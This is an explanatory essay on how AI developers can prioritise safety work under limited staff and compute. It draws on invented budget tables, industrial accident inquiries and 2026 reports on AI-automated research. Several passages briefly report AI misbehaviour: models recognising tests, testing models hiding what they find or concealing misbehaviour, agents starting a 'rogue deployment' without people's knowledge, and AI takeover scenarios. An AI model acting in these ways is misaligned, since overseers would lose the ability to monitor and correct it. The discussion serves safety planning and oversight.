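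A developer can choose sensibly between options even if it doesn't know how productive its safety work is. Gan looks for one fixed division of compute that works reasonably well under 13 assumptions about safety research. In ten of these cases, safety work doesn't also make models more capable. With the 11.5% limit on lost services, the risk in each of those ten is within 0.15 percentage points of what the best fixed division for that case would achieve. In the other three, safety work does advance capability, and the gap can reach 5.9 points because a developer that knew this could do more of it within the limit. Promising a particular result by a particular date is much harder. A developer that does so could at least publish the slowest rate of progress that would still let it keep the promise, so that outsiders could see early on whether the work was falling behind.

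## How should a developer decide what comes first?

A developer that can neither find more specialists nor delay its release has to leave some promised work undone. The invented developer with 40 specialists has 480 person-weeks available, but its four commitments need 550. How much safety it loses depends on the rule it uses to choose which work to leave undone.

To compare the rules, suppose that completing a commitment reduces risk by the number of points in the table, and that doing part of the work reduces it proportionally. The points are also invented.

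| Commitment | Person-weeks needed | Benefit if complete | Benefit per person-week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | 60 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Evaluations | 200 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Red-teaming | 140 | 28 | 0.2 |
| Interpretability | 150 | 15 | 0.1 |

### The most benefit per person-week

An economist would probably fund the commitments from the top of this table down. Incident response, evaluations and red-teaming take 400 person-weeks, which leaves 80 for interpretability, or 53% of what it needs. The total benefit is 98 + 8 = 106 points out of a possible 113. No other plan does better, because moving a week from any of the other three to interpretability would gain 0.1 points and lose at least 0.2.

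This plan uses only 89 of the 100 units of compute, so staff time is what limits it. An extra person-week would add 0.1 points, and an extra unit of compute would add nothing. This holds until the developer has added about three specialists, when the extra interpretability work will have used up the spare compute. A fourth specialist would then add almost nothing without more compute.

If a partly kept promise is worth nothing, the best total is 98. The developer should then drop interpretability entirely instead of doing only part of it.

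The ranking depends heavily on the guess that interpretability is worth 15 points. If it were worth more than 30, it would yield more than 0.2 points per person-week, and the developer should cut evaluations or red-teaming first. Nobody has measured these benefits, and people who disagree about what interpretability displaces would give very different estimates.

Researchers are trying to produce better risk estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks cyberattacks into steps and estimates how AI changes each one, so that defenders can spend scarce resources on the bottlenecks. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback did a similar analysis for the space shuttle, estimating that failures of its heat-resistant tiles would destroy it on about one mission in 1,000. About 85% of that risk came from 15% of the tiled area, so a square metre there carried roughly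 32 times as much risk as one elsewhere. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's official inquiry into the loss of that shuttle, praises this kind of analysis for helping managers concentrate their resources, and finds that NASA had not made full use of it.

But a risk model can rank only the dangers it includes. The 1990 study covered the shuttle's tiles, and the foam that led to the loss of Columbia hit the carbon heat-shield panels on the front edge of a wing. AI developers know far less about their risks than NASA knew about its tiles.

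### When half the work doesn't bring half the benefit

The benefits of real safety work are rarely proportional to the time spent. The first tests of a model usually reveal more than later ones. Suppose the last 50 person-weeks of evaluations mostly repeat earlier tests and add only 2 of the 40 points. Moving those weeks to interpretability would gain 5 points and lose 2, bringing the total to 109. A manager therefore needs to know what the last week of each activity adds, which can be much less than the average week adds. Diminishing returns are also a good reason to spread investment across interpretability, behavioural evaluation, monitoring and other fields, as Barez and colleagues advise.

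Spreading resources works badly if a project needs a minimum amount of effort before it is useful. If interpretability produced no benefit until it was two-thirds complete, the 80 person-weeks in the original plan would be wasted. The developer should then move another 20 person-weeks from evaluations to reach the 100-week minimum. This lowers the evaluations score by 4 points and raises the interpretability score by 10, so the total rises from 98 to 104.

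Some safety work is worth little unless other work is also done. Red-teaming, for example, reduces risk only if engineers fix what it finds. Evaluations might depend on interpretability in a similar way, if models often recognise tests and evaluators need detectors to know which results to trust. Suppose half the benefit of evaluations depends on such detectors and grows with the share of interpretability work completed. The original plan then brings about 97 points, while completing interpretability and halving red-teaming brings 99. This changes the order of priority, even though interpretability's direct benefit is still 15 points.

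Payoffs can also come late. Suppose completing the interpretability work has a 30% chance of producing a tool worth 12 points in each of the next five quarters. This adds 18 points on average, so the work is worth 33 points in total and should come before evaluations and red-teaming.

### Rules that need fewer estimates

Developers can avoid estimating benefits by putting legal duties first. Companies shouldn't break the law, and legislators have at least consulted people outside the company about what matters. The plan in the example stays the same, because the EU Code doesn't require interpretability, so interpretability still gets whatever is left.

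The March 2005 explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people and injured 180, illustrates both the strength and the weakness of this rule. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), which investigates industrial accidents, found that BP could not show it had ever done a legally required study of the refinery's pressure-relief equipment. The study was 13 years overdue. One investigator said the explosion would probably not have happened if the refinery had fully followed the federal safety standard.

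The refinery did increase its maintenance spending in 2004, but most of the increase went to environmental compliance and to responding to accidents and breakdowns. Preventive maintenance still got too little attention. An AI developer that always funds legal duties and incidents first could neglect slower preventive research in the same way.

Cutting every team by the same percentage is simpler still. In the example, each team would get 87% of the staff time it needs, and the total benefit would be 98.6. This is reasonable if nobody can compare the teams' work, or if arguing over priorities would take weeks. But the developer would completely fulfill none of its four promises, so the benefit would be zero if partial work didn't count. Teams can also exploit the rule by exaggerating their needs. If the interpretability team asked for 300 person-weeks instead of 150, every team would get 69%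 of its request, which is more than the interpretability team needs and nearly a third less than the others need.

Many jobs can't shrink by a fixed percentage. In 1999 BP's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending across the company's refineries. At Texas City, managers reduced the number of control-room operators for one group of units from two to one, and in 2003 they gave the remaining operator another unit to run. A hazard review that year recommended a second operator whenever a unit started up. BP never acted on the recommendation, and the explosion happened during a startup. An outside audit in 2003 had warned of "insufficient resources to achieve all commitments". BP disputed that its budget cuts had harmed safety, according to EHS Today's *CSB*.

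A fixed minimum share can protect work that would otherwise always come last. For example, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring AI companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the results, or give that compute to outside safety nonprofits. The share would start at around 5%, low enough that little harm would follow even if companies misused all of it. It could rise to about 25% once the rules were producing safety research without advancing capabilities much.

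The same idea works within a safety budget. If the 40-specialist developer reserved 20% of its staff time for interpretability, it would have to take 16 person-weeks from red-teaming, and the total would fall only from 106 to 104.4. The minimum does more harm when incidents take up more time. If they took 150 person-weeks, evaluations and red-teaming would be 106 person-weeks short, compared with 10 if interpretability could give up all its time. A team can also use its guaranteed share on work of little value.

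A cautious developer might instead choose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. A plan's regret is how much less benefit it brings than the best plan the developer could have chosen if it had known the truth. Suppose interpretability is worth either 15 or 45 points. If the developer takes all 70 missing person-weeks from interpretability, it has no regret in the first case and a regret of 7 points in the second. If it takes them all from red-teaming, it has a regret of 7 points in the first case and none in the second. Taking 35 from each gives a regret of 3.5 points in both cases, which is the smallest worst case available.

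This rule suits a developer that has no idea which value is right, but it ignores probabilities. If there were only a 5% chance that interpretability was worth 45 points, cutting interpretability alone would have an average regret of 0.35 points, a tenth of what the cautious plan loses. A far-fetched value can also determine the plan. Replacing the 45 with 150 would make the rule take 62 of the 70 person-weeks from red-teaming, however unlikely 150 was.

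The remaining rule is to start with the work that the developer must finish before making a dangerous decision, either to release a model or to give it new powers. In the earlier release-window example, evaluations and red-teaming were 20 person-weeks short. Under this rule, the 40 specialists would finish all of that work, and the release would wait half a week. The staff shortage would delay the release instead of making it more dangerous. But long-term research is rarely required for any particular decision, so it may never come first. The rule also doesn't rank the work that isn't required for such a decision.

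The table applies all six rules to the example. Where a rule takes time from either evaluations or red-teaming, the table assumes red-teaming.

| Rule | Person-weeks cut | Total benefit | Benefit from finished promises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most benefit per person-week | 70 from interpretability | 106 | 98 |
| Legal duties first | 70 from interpretability | 106 | 98 |
| Gating work first, then incident response | 70 from interpretability | 106 | 98 |
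| Minimum of 20% for interpretability | 54 from interpretability, 16 from red-teaming | 104.4 | 70 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 35 from interpretability, 35 from red-teaming | 102.5 | 70 |
| Equal cuts | 13% from everything | 98.6 | 0 |

The top three rules agree only because interpretability comes last under each of them. If interpretability were worth 45 points, putting the work with the most benefit per person-week first would give 129 points. Putting legal duties or gating work first would give 122, less than the 124.8 from equal cuts.

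A combination is probably best for most developers. They can treat legal duties and gating work as requirements, protect a small minimum for long-term research, and allocate the rest according to benefit per unit of the scarcest resource. They would then need to estimate benefits only for that last part of the budget.

### What practitioners advise

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI models safely even if they can't be trusted, usually looks for the most safety for a given loss of usefulness to the developer, counting lost time as part of that loss. According to its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, this approach fits a developer that cares about the risks but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful rival is a year behind. It also fits a company whose employees can demand safety measures up to a certain loss of usefulness and choose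 the measures themselves.

The approach is poorly suited to a company that acts mainly to satisfy regulators, the public or badly informed staff. Such a company will try to satisfy those people with as few resources as possible, which may not be the most efficient way to reduce risk. In such cases, Redwood Research advises people who want more safety to judge each measure separately, considering how easily outsiders could check it and how hard it would be to get the company to adopt it.

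Any developer that has made many public promises has a reason to favor safety work that outsiders can easily see, such as a published evaluation, over less visible work, such as a quiet improvement in security. A developer could reduce this bias by ranking its safety work by risk before listing what it has to do for outsiders. Its managers could then compare the two lists to see how much other safety work their promises were displacing.

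In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines a company where almost nobody cares about the risk that AI models will turn against their developers. The exceptions are ten employees with perhaps 3% of the company's compute. They are free to start projects but have little influence, so their measures have to use few resources and must not make colleagues' work harder. Otherwise the company will undo those measures. Their scarcest resource is their colleagues' patience, so they should choose whatever reduces risk most for the inconvenience it causes. Shlegeris therefore favours methods whose complexity only one team has to deal with.

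Commenters on the essay doubted its numbers. Ten people out of 1,000 researchers would get 1% of the compute if it were divided equally, but one commenter lowered this to 0.3%, because safety teams tend to use less and the company would value their work less. The same commenter thought the team could still do useful work with that amount. The bigger objection was that almost anything useful the team did would change how other people work. Drawing on experience at Google, the commenter thought the team might still be able to review records of how the company uses its own models after the fact, especially if it combined this with analysis the company wanted anyway.

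The disagreement matters for larger safety teams too. A plan that counts only the safety team's own hours leaves out the time that safety work takes from everyone else. Suppose a new security check takes the safety team 5 person-weeks to build and then takes 400 engineers an hour each per week. Over a 12-week quarter, the engineers lose 120 person-weeks. The total is 125 person-weeks, 25 times what the safety team's plan counts, though the check might still be worth it.

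### How a launch date weakened NASA's safety work

Any rule for setting priorities can fail if the release date overrides it. The space shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The inquiry blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam, and devoted part of its report to schedule pressure.

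NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 by 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA feared losing political support if it missed the date. The plan was realistic when managers approved it in 2001, but delays used up the spare time until NASA had to launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Every month, managers told the head of NASA how many spare days were left, and headquarters sent out a screensaver that counted down to the launch.

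Staff found extra days by working through holidays, doing tasks in parallel and reducing some tests. By December 2002 the programme was skipping or postponing some tests it had previously required, and managers still expected to be one or two months late. Seven flight controllers worked on Columbia's last mission without current certification, and NASA had scheduled five of them for the next one.

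The pressure coincided with a change in how NASA treated foam. In October 2002 a large piece came off during another launch and hit one of the booster rockets. NASA had classed every earlier known loss of foam from that part of the fuel tank as an anomaly, which it had to resolve or show to be safe before the next flight. This time managers asked only for a study, due after the next launch, and later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's launch.

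Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there had been no undue schedule pressure. Many employees disagreed, and the Board concluded that the evidence supported them. It was more cautious about whether the pressure contributed to the accident, and wrote only that the launch date might have influenced how managers handled the foam. Inquiries study disasters, so they can't show how often organisations work to tight schedules without an accident.

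Still, an AI developer could easily repeat the pattern. The Board described how each decision to spend less or move faster adds a small amount of risk, until managers no longer know the total. If four safety teams each shorten their tests slightly to meet a release date, risk could build up in the same way. NASA's employees found it hard to admit they couldn't meet a deadline, and colleagues praised them for every day they saved.

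The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA keep to a flight schedule "consistent with available resources" and regularly check whether its deadlines were adding risk. The inquiry into the loss of the shuttle Challenger had recommended almost the same thing in 1986, so the advice alone was evidently not enough. The Board recalls that the earlier inquiry also found what it called a "silent safety" system, which budget cuts had left short of people, independence and authority. Schedule pressure was still a problem in February 2026, when NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that more than 30 launch attempts for a crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Michigan Public, 2026).

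### Promises that fit together

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by writing its promises as a set, starting with a plan of the resources they need. The plan would list the person-weeks and compute for each promise, with totals for the quarter and for each release window. By contrast, Merritt (2007), who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that BP's Texas City refinery had a "checkbook mentality". The refinery spent only the money it had, even when this was too little to deal with the risks it had identified. The Board recommended that companies review the effect on safety before they cut budgets or reorganise. A developer could promise to do this before it moves people out of its safety teams.

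The developer should also publish its order of priority, so that staff don't have to negotiate one during a crisis. It needs spare capacity as well, because urgent cases wait far too long when everyone is already busy.

A developer can make promises that depend on future events. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, recommends that companies commit to specific responses if particular warning signs appear. People who disagree about how likely a danger is may still agree on what to do if it arrives. A company could also promise to adopt a measure once all its main rivals do, if adopting it alone would be burdensome and achieve little. It would then need to explain what would count as proof that its rivals had adopted the measure. AI Lab Watch also advises companies to distinguish plans from binding commitments.

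IFP, a think tank, proposes that if AI begins to automate AI research in ways that pass a risk threshold, policy should encourage companies to move resources from the risky work to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. A developer could adopt a smaller version, such as a promise to move 20 engineers to security whenever a model reaches a given level of cyber capability. The developer would need to name the engineers' teams beforehand, because otherwise it would be relying on people who already had other urgent work.

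The most important rule is that a developer should delay a release if required work is unfinished. Someone who isn't responsible for the release date should decide whether the work is finished.

The table shows how the developer with 40 specialists could rewrite its four promises. It uses the earlier assumption that incidents take 30 person-weeks in a quiet quarter and 150 in a bad one.

| Promise, in order of priority | Person-weeks in a quiet quarter | Person-weeks in a bad quarter |
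|---|---|---|
| Respond fully to every incident | 30 | 150 |
| Spend at least 32 person-weeks on interpretability | 32 | 32 |
| Complete evaluations and red-teaming before any release | 340 | 298, and another 42 after the quarter ends |
| Use any remaining time for interpretability | 78 | 0 |
| **Total in the quarter** | **480** | **480** |

The developer keeps all these promises in both quiet and bad quarters. In a bad quarter, the release is about a week late if all 40 specialists can help finish the tests. The original promises would have needed 520 person-weeks even in a quiet quarter, so the developer would have broken at least one of them every quarter.

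The 78 person-weeks of extra interpretability work serve as the reserve. This works only if the interpretability researchers can help with incidents, which probably requires training them beforehand. Interpretability gets 110 person-weeks in a quiet quarter and 32 in a bad one, instead of the 150 the developer originally promised. If the research needs more than 32 person-weeks to be useful, the developer should set a higher minimum and accept longer delays.

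Delaying a release does not relieve a developer of its duties for models already in use, such as reporting incidents, so the developer should keep enough staff for these duties whatever happens to the next model.

### Are flexible promises too easy to escape?

A company can abuse every one of these provisions. It could declare every quarter a bad one and never do more than the minimum on interpretability. It could decide that a warning sign hasn't quite appeared, or make a promise that depends on rivals who will never agree. It could also redefine which tests a release requires. Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the Challenger accident, saw this happen at NASA. When engineers couldn't keep up with the schedule, he wrote, "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time", often with arguments that seemed logical.

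Rigid promises don't prevent this. Anthropic's promise to pause was fairly strict, and the company rewrote it before having to act on it. A company that can't keep a promise will eventually break, reinterpret or change it, and outsiders have little say in which. If the company writes down the exceptions in advance, outsiders can at least see when it goes beyond them.

The exceptions should therefore be specific, and the developer should disclose each use. Within a week of reducing interpretability work to the minimum, it could announce the change, give the number of person-weeks that incidents had taken, and let an auditor check the figure. Outsiders could then look for patterns. If incidents justify the exception in one quarter out of four on average, and the quarters are independent, an honest developer would use it in three or more quarters of a year only about 5% of the time. A developer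 that reported this would have to explain whether it had been unlucky, had underestimated its incidents or was misusing the exception. It could also promise never to use the exception two quarters in a row without delaying its next release.

Audits of compute would help too. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that auditors need to see how a company uses nearly all its compute, because it could otherwise do prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors. Auditors need the same access to judge a safety budget, because if they see only the safety team's chips, they can confirm that the team was short of compute but not whether the company had plenty elsewhere.

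These measures answer only part of the objection. An auditor can count person-weeks and chip-hours, but judging whether an evaluation was thorough or a warning sign has appeared is much harder, and a company that defines those terms can still weaken them. Flexible promises are useful where outsiders can check the conditions, but a developer should allow no exceptions to its few most important promises, such as not releasing a model before its dangerous-capability tests are finished. It can make such a promise unconditional because it can always delay the release.

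## Can automation, outside testers or a slower pace remove the conflict?

A developer that has promised more than its safety teams can do could add staff and compute, hand some of the work to AI models, rely on outside testers or slow its releases. Each of these can ease the conflict. But a developer can get new chips much faster than it can hire experienced staff, people still have to check the models' work, and incidents continue even when the next release is delayed.

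### Will growth solve the problem?

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

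The hypothetical developer with 40 specialists had 100 units of compute and needed 110. If its compute quadrupled every year, and the safety teams kept their share and needed no more than before, it would close that gap in less than a month.

Safety work will need more resources, but money can meet some of the new needs. Monitoring that adds 20% to the inference it covers will still add about 20% when inference quadruples. Evaluation tasks have to become about ten times longer each year to keep up with the models. That is faster than spending is growing, but the cost of the tasks starts low. A hundred human attempts at $15,000 each would cost $1.5 million, which is about 20 minutes of Anthropic's compute spending.

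Money helps less with work that only people can do. If the activity of Anthropic's agents grew fourfold a year and the same proportion of cases reached human reviewers, those reviewers would go from 50 transcripts a week today to 200 after one year and 800 after two.

Under the EU Code, one sign of a qualified evaluator is three years' work in a relevant field, and higher salaries can't shorten the time it takes to gain that experience. A rich developer can hire experienced evaluators from a rival, a university or a government institute, but that leaves the previous employer with fewer.

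New staff also take up their colleagues' time. Suppose the developer with 40 specialists hires 20 more at the start of a 12-week quarter, nominally adding 240 person-weeks. If each newcomer is half as productive as an experienced colleague and takes up a quarter of one colleague's time (invented figures), the team gains 120 person-weeks and loses 60. The net gain of 60 doesn't cover the shortfall of 70, even with a team 50% larger. The same 20 people would easily cover it a few quarters later, so a developer has to hire well before its commitments are due.

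### How much research does AI already do?

Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic based the figure on a sample of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records.

The sample is large, but it could miss work that leaves little trace, such as a conversation about which experiment to run. The result also depends on how Anthropic, which was measuring itself, decided who had led each task.

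The share of tasks AI does also doesn't measure how much labour it has saved. Suppose people do 100 tasks, and Claude leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude's share is then 26%, but people have as much to do as before. Some of Claude's work seems to be of this kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

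OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents all day, often several at once. The research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*.

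For planning, it is more useful to know how often people have to intervene. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and needed help or failed on the rest. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, so a manager can't apply one success rate to every kind of work.

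METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Doubling is a lot less than the eightfold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic reports. One reason is that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this as a case of Amdahl's law. If a share p of some work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

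1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. If coding was half the work and became eight times faster, the whole would be only 1.8 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued on similar grounds that eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much research, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the model.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that its latest model had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true effect was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised another of the company's surveys for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

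### Which safety work can models take over?

Agents do best when somebody has already defined success. Anthropic had a group of them work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined running time, at a compute cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

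The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic releases.

A lot of safety work is repetitive enough for AI agents to help. They can run evaluations and retry the ones that fail, search logs after an incident, try variations of known attacks and label features for interpretability researchers. People still have to choose which dangers to test for, judge whether a good result means the model is safe or that it recognised the test, and decide how much risk to accept. Nobody has a scoring rule for those decisions. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

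Models may get better at such judgements. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher's choice had sent a session off course, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model's answer was rated better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher could have done better, so the results show improvement but not that models generally have better judgement than people.

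Developers also have reason to distrust the models. METR concluded in its first Frontier Risk Report that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. A developer that uses one model to test another therefore has to consider whether the testing model might hide what it finds.

Where delegation works, it reduces the staff time needed but requires more compute. Suppose agents take over 100 of the 550 person-weeks that the four commitments need, using 15 extra units of compute (these figures are also invented). The specialists then have 450 person-weeks of work and 480 available, so they can finish if checking the agents takes no more than 30. The developer now needs 125 units of compute instead of 110, which is 25 more than it has. If its compute grows fourfold each year, it could add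 those 25 units in about two months.

Udinmwen reports that some researchers use as much as $23,000 of compute a day on coding agents. If all 40 specialists used that much for 60 working days, they would spend about $55 million. This is only about half a percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter, but a safety team with a small fixed share of the chips might not get that much compute.

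### Automation also speeds up the work that needs checking

Capabilities researchers have the same agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, and argues that automation could widen or narrow it.

Agents could narrow the gap because they leave detailed logs, people can monitor them continuously, and they give researchers more time for checking. They could also widen it by producing more experiments and code than anyone can review. Staff who stop doing the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes, and a company may use the time it saves to advance capabilities. Chan and colleagues add that safety research may be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure, especially if models hide misbehaviour.

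Suppose faster research doubles the number of releases that need testing. To keep up without more staff, the safety teams would have to halve the staff time they spend on each release. Agents would have to take over half of the work, even if they did it instantly and nobody had to check it. If they could take over only 40%, the teams would need 20% more staff than before.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so the acceleration may well continue. It is unclear whether AI helps safety teams as much as it helps other teams. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track this, starting with tests and staff surveys, and record how researchers spend their time. Without such records, a developer that automates its safety work won't know whether that work is catching up or falling further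 behind.

### What can outsiders take on?

Outside evaluators add to the people available for testing, but the developer's own staff have to host them. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. If each interview took two hours of an employee's time, including preparation, the total would be less than one person-week. Anthropic's staff probably spent much more time arranging access, collecting data, answering questions and deciding what to redact, but the company hasn't published a figure.

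Anthropic plans to host several such groups, which could take a lot of staff time unless much of the preparation is shared. Suppose each visit takes 10 person-weeks of staff time, 7 of which go into preparing data and access that any group could use. Four separate visits would take 40 person-weeks, a twelfth of the time the 40 specialists have in a quarter. If the developer did the shared preparation once, the four visits would take 19 person-weeks in total.

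Outside review gives the developer a second opinion that can differ from its own. METR thought the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Criticism like this improves decisions, but it also gives the developer's staff more to investigate, and the developer still has to make the release decision.

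Government institutes can offer knowledge that a company can't easily hire. In 2025, for example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration helped Anthropic build a classifier to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. But the institutes recruit many of the same specialists as the companies, and outside testers who get a model only days before release can't take over much of the work.

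Developers can also test each other's models or share their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in 2025. The exercise gave each company a second opinion, but it didn't reduce either company's work before release because the models were already public.

Developers could save much more by building tests together. Suppose a test takes 60 person-weeks to build and each developer needs another 10 to run it. Four developers working separately would use 280 person-weeks. If they built the test together, they would use 100, or 25 each instead of 70. Adapting the test to each developer's systems would use up some of the savings, and developers may refuse to share material that reveals how their models work.

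Another drawback of sharing is that when a shared test misses a danger, every developer misses it at once. If two different tests each miss a danger 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time, compared with 20% for a single shared test. Developers should therefore share the expensive routine parts, such as software and simulated environments, and keep separate red teams.

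### The case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that developers should also improve their models more slowly so that prevention can keep up. He was motivated partly by the pace of AI progress, which he thinks has been extremely fast since about the summer of 2026, and partly by the Hugging Face break-in. According to a commentary on the piece by Downes (2026), Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

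In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would make a slowdown possible, according to the AI Futures Project.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a more specific rule. Developers would adopt common limits on their models and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a milestone. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. The next model would have to wait for the safety work, so a developer would have less reason to cut that work to meet a deadline. But nobody knows how long it would take to reach a milestone, and developers might be tempted to choose easy ones.

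Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), supports shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure.

If one company slows down, its rivals might not. Anthropic has said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This is a good objection to one company pausing alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that binds all the leading companies. A purely American agreement would still leave out Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the American models they could learn from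 or steal would be less capable. That is plausible, but it would protect the American lead only if Chinese companies depend heavily on those models.

Delay also harms people who would have benefited from AI sooner. Amodei acknowledges this and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A market leader also has a commercial interest in slowing its competitors, so outsiders should judge any proposed slowdown by whether it constrains the company proposing it.

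A badly designed limit could even restrict safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research fall outside a cap. Their definition excludes narrow safety work, but they suggest dropping that exclusion if the definition proves too hard to apply. Safety teams would then have to compete with capabilities teams for the same limited compute.

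Slowing down may not provide enough time either. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and propose using the year to agree on more lasting rules. In Gan's model, extra time reduces risk only if safety research is productive enough.

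### Which duties continue during a delay?

A delay gives a developer more time to test its next model, but monitoring and incident response still take staff time every week.

Let W be the work that a developer has to finish before release, B the staff time it has each week, and c the staff time that continuing duties take each week. The work then needs

W / (B − c) weeks.

In the 40-specialist example, evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability need 490 person-weeks. Incidents take 60 person-weeks in a 12-week quarter, which occupies 5 specialists and leaves 35 for the other work. Those 35 would need 14 weeks to finish it, so a two-week delay would let the developer keep all four promises. The delay would also provide enough compute if the supply continued at the same weekly rate. If incidents took 150 person-weeks a quarter, the other work would need almost 18 weeks, and if continuing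 duties took up all 40 specialists, no delay would be long enough.

Slowing down can add to these duties. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, their example company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and gives much of the difference to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Misuse classifiers go from 4% to 11%. If incident work doubled as customer use grew, to 10 person-weeks a week, the 40 specialists would need more than 16 weeks instead of 14. A developer that slows down should therefore hire more people for monitoring and incident response before it moves compute to customers.
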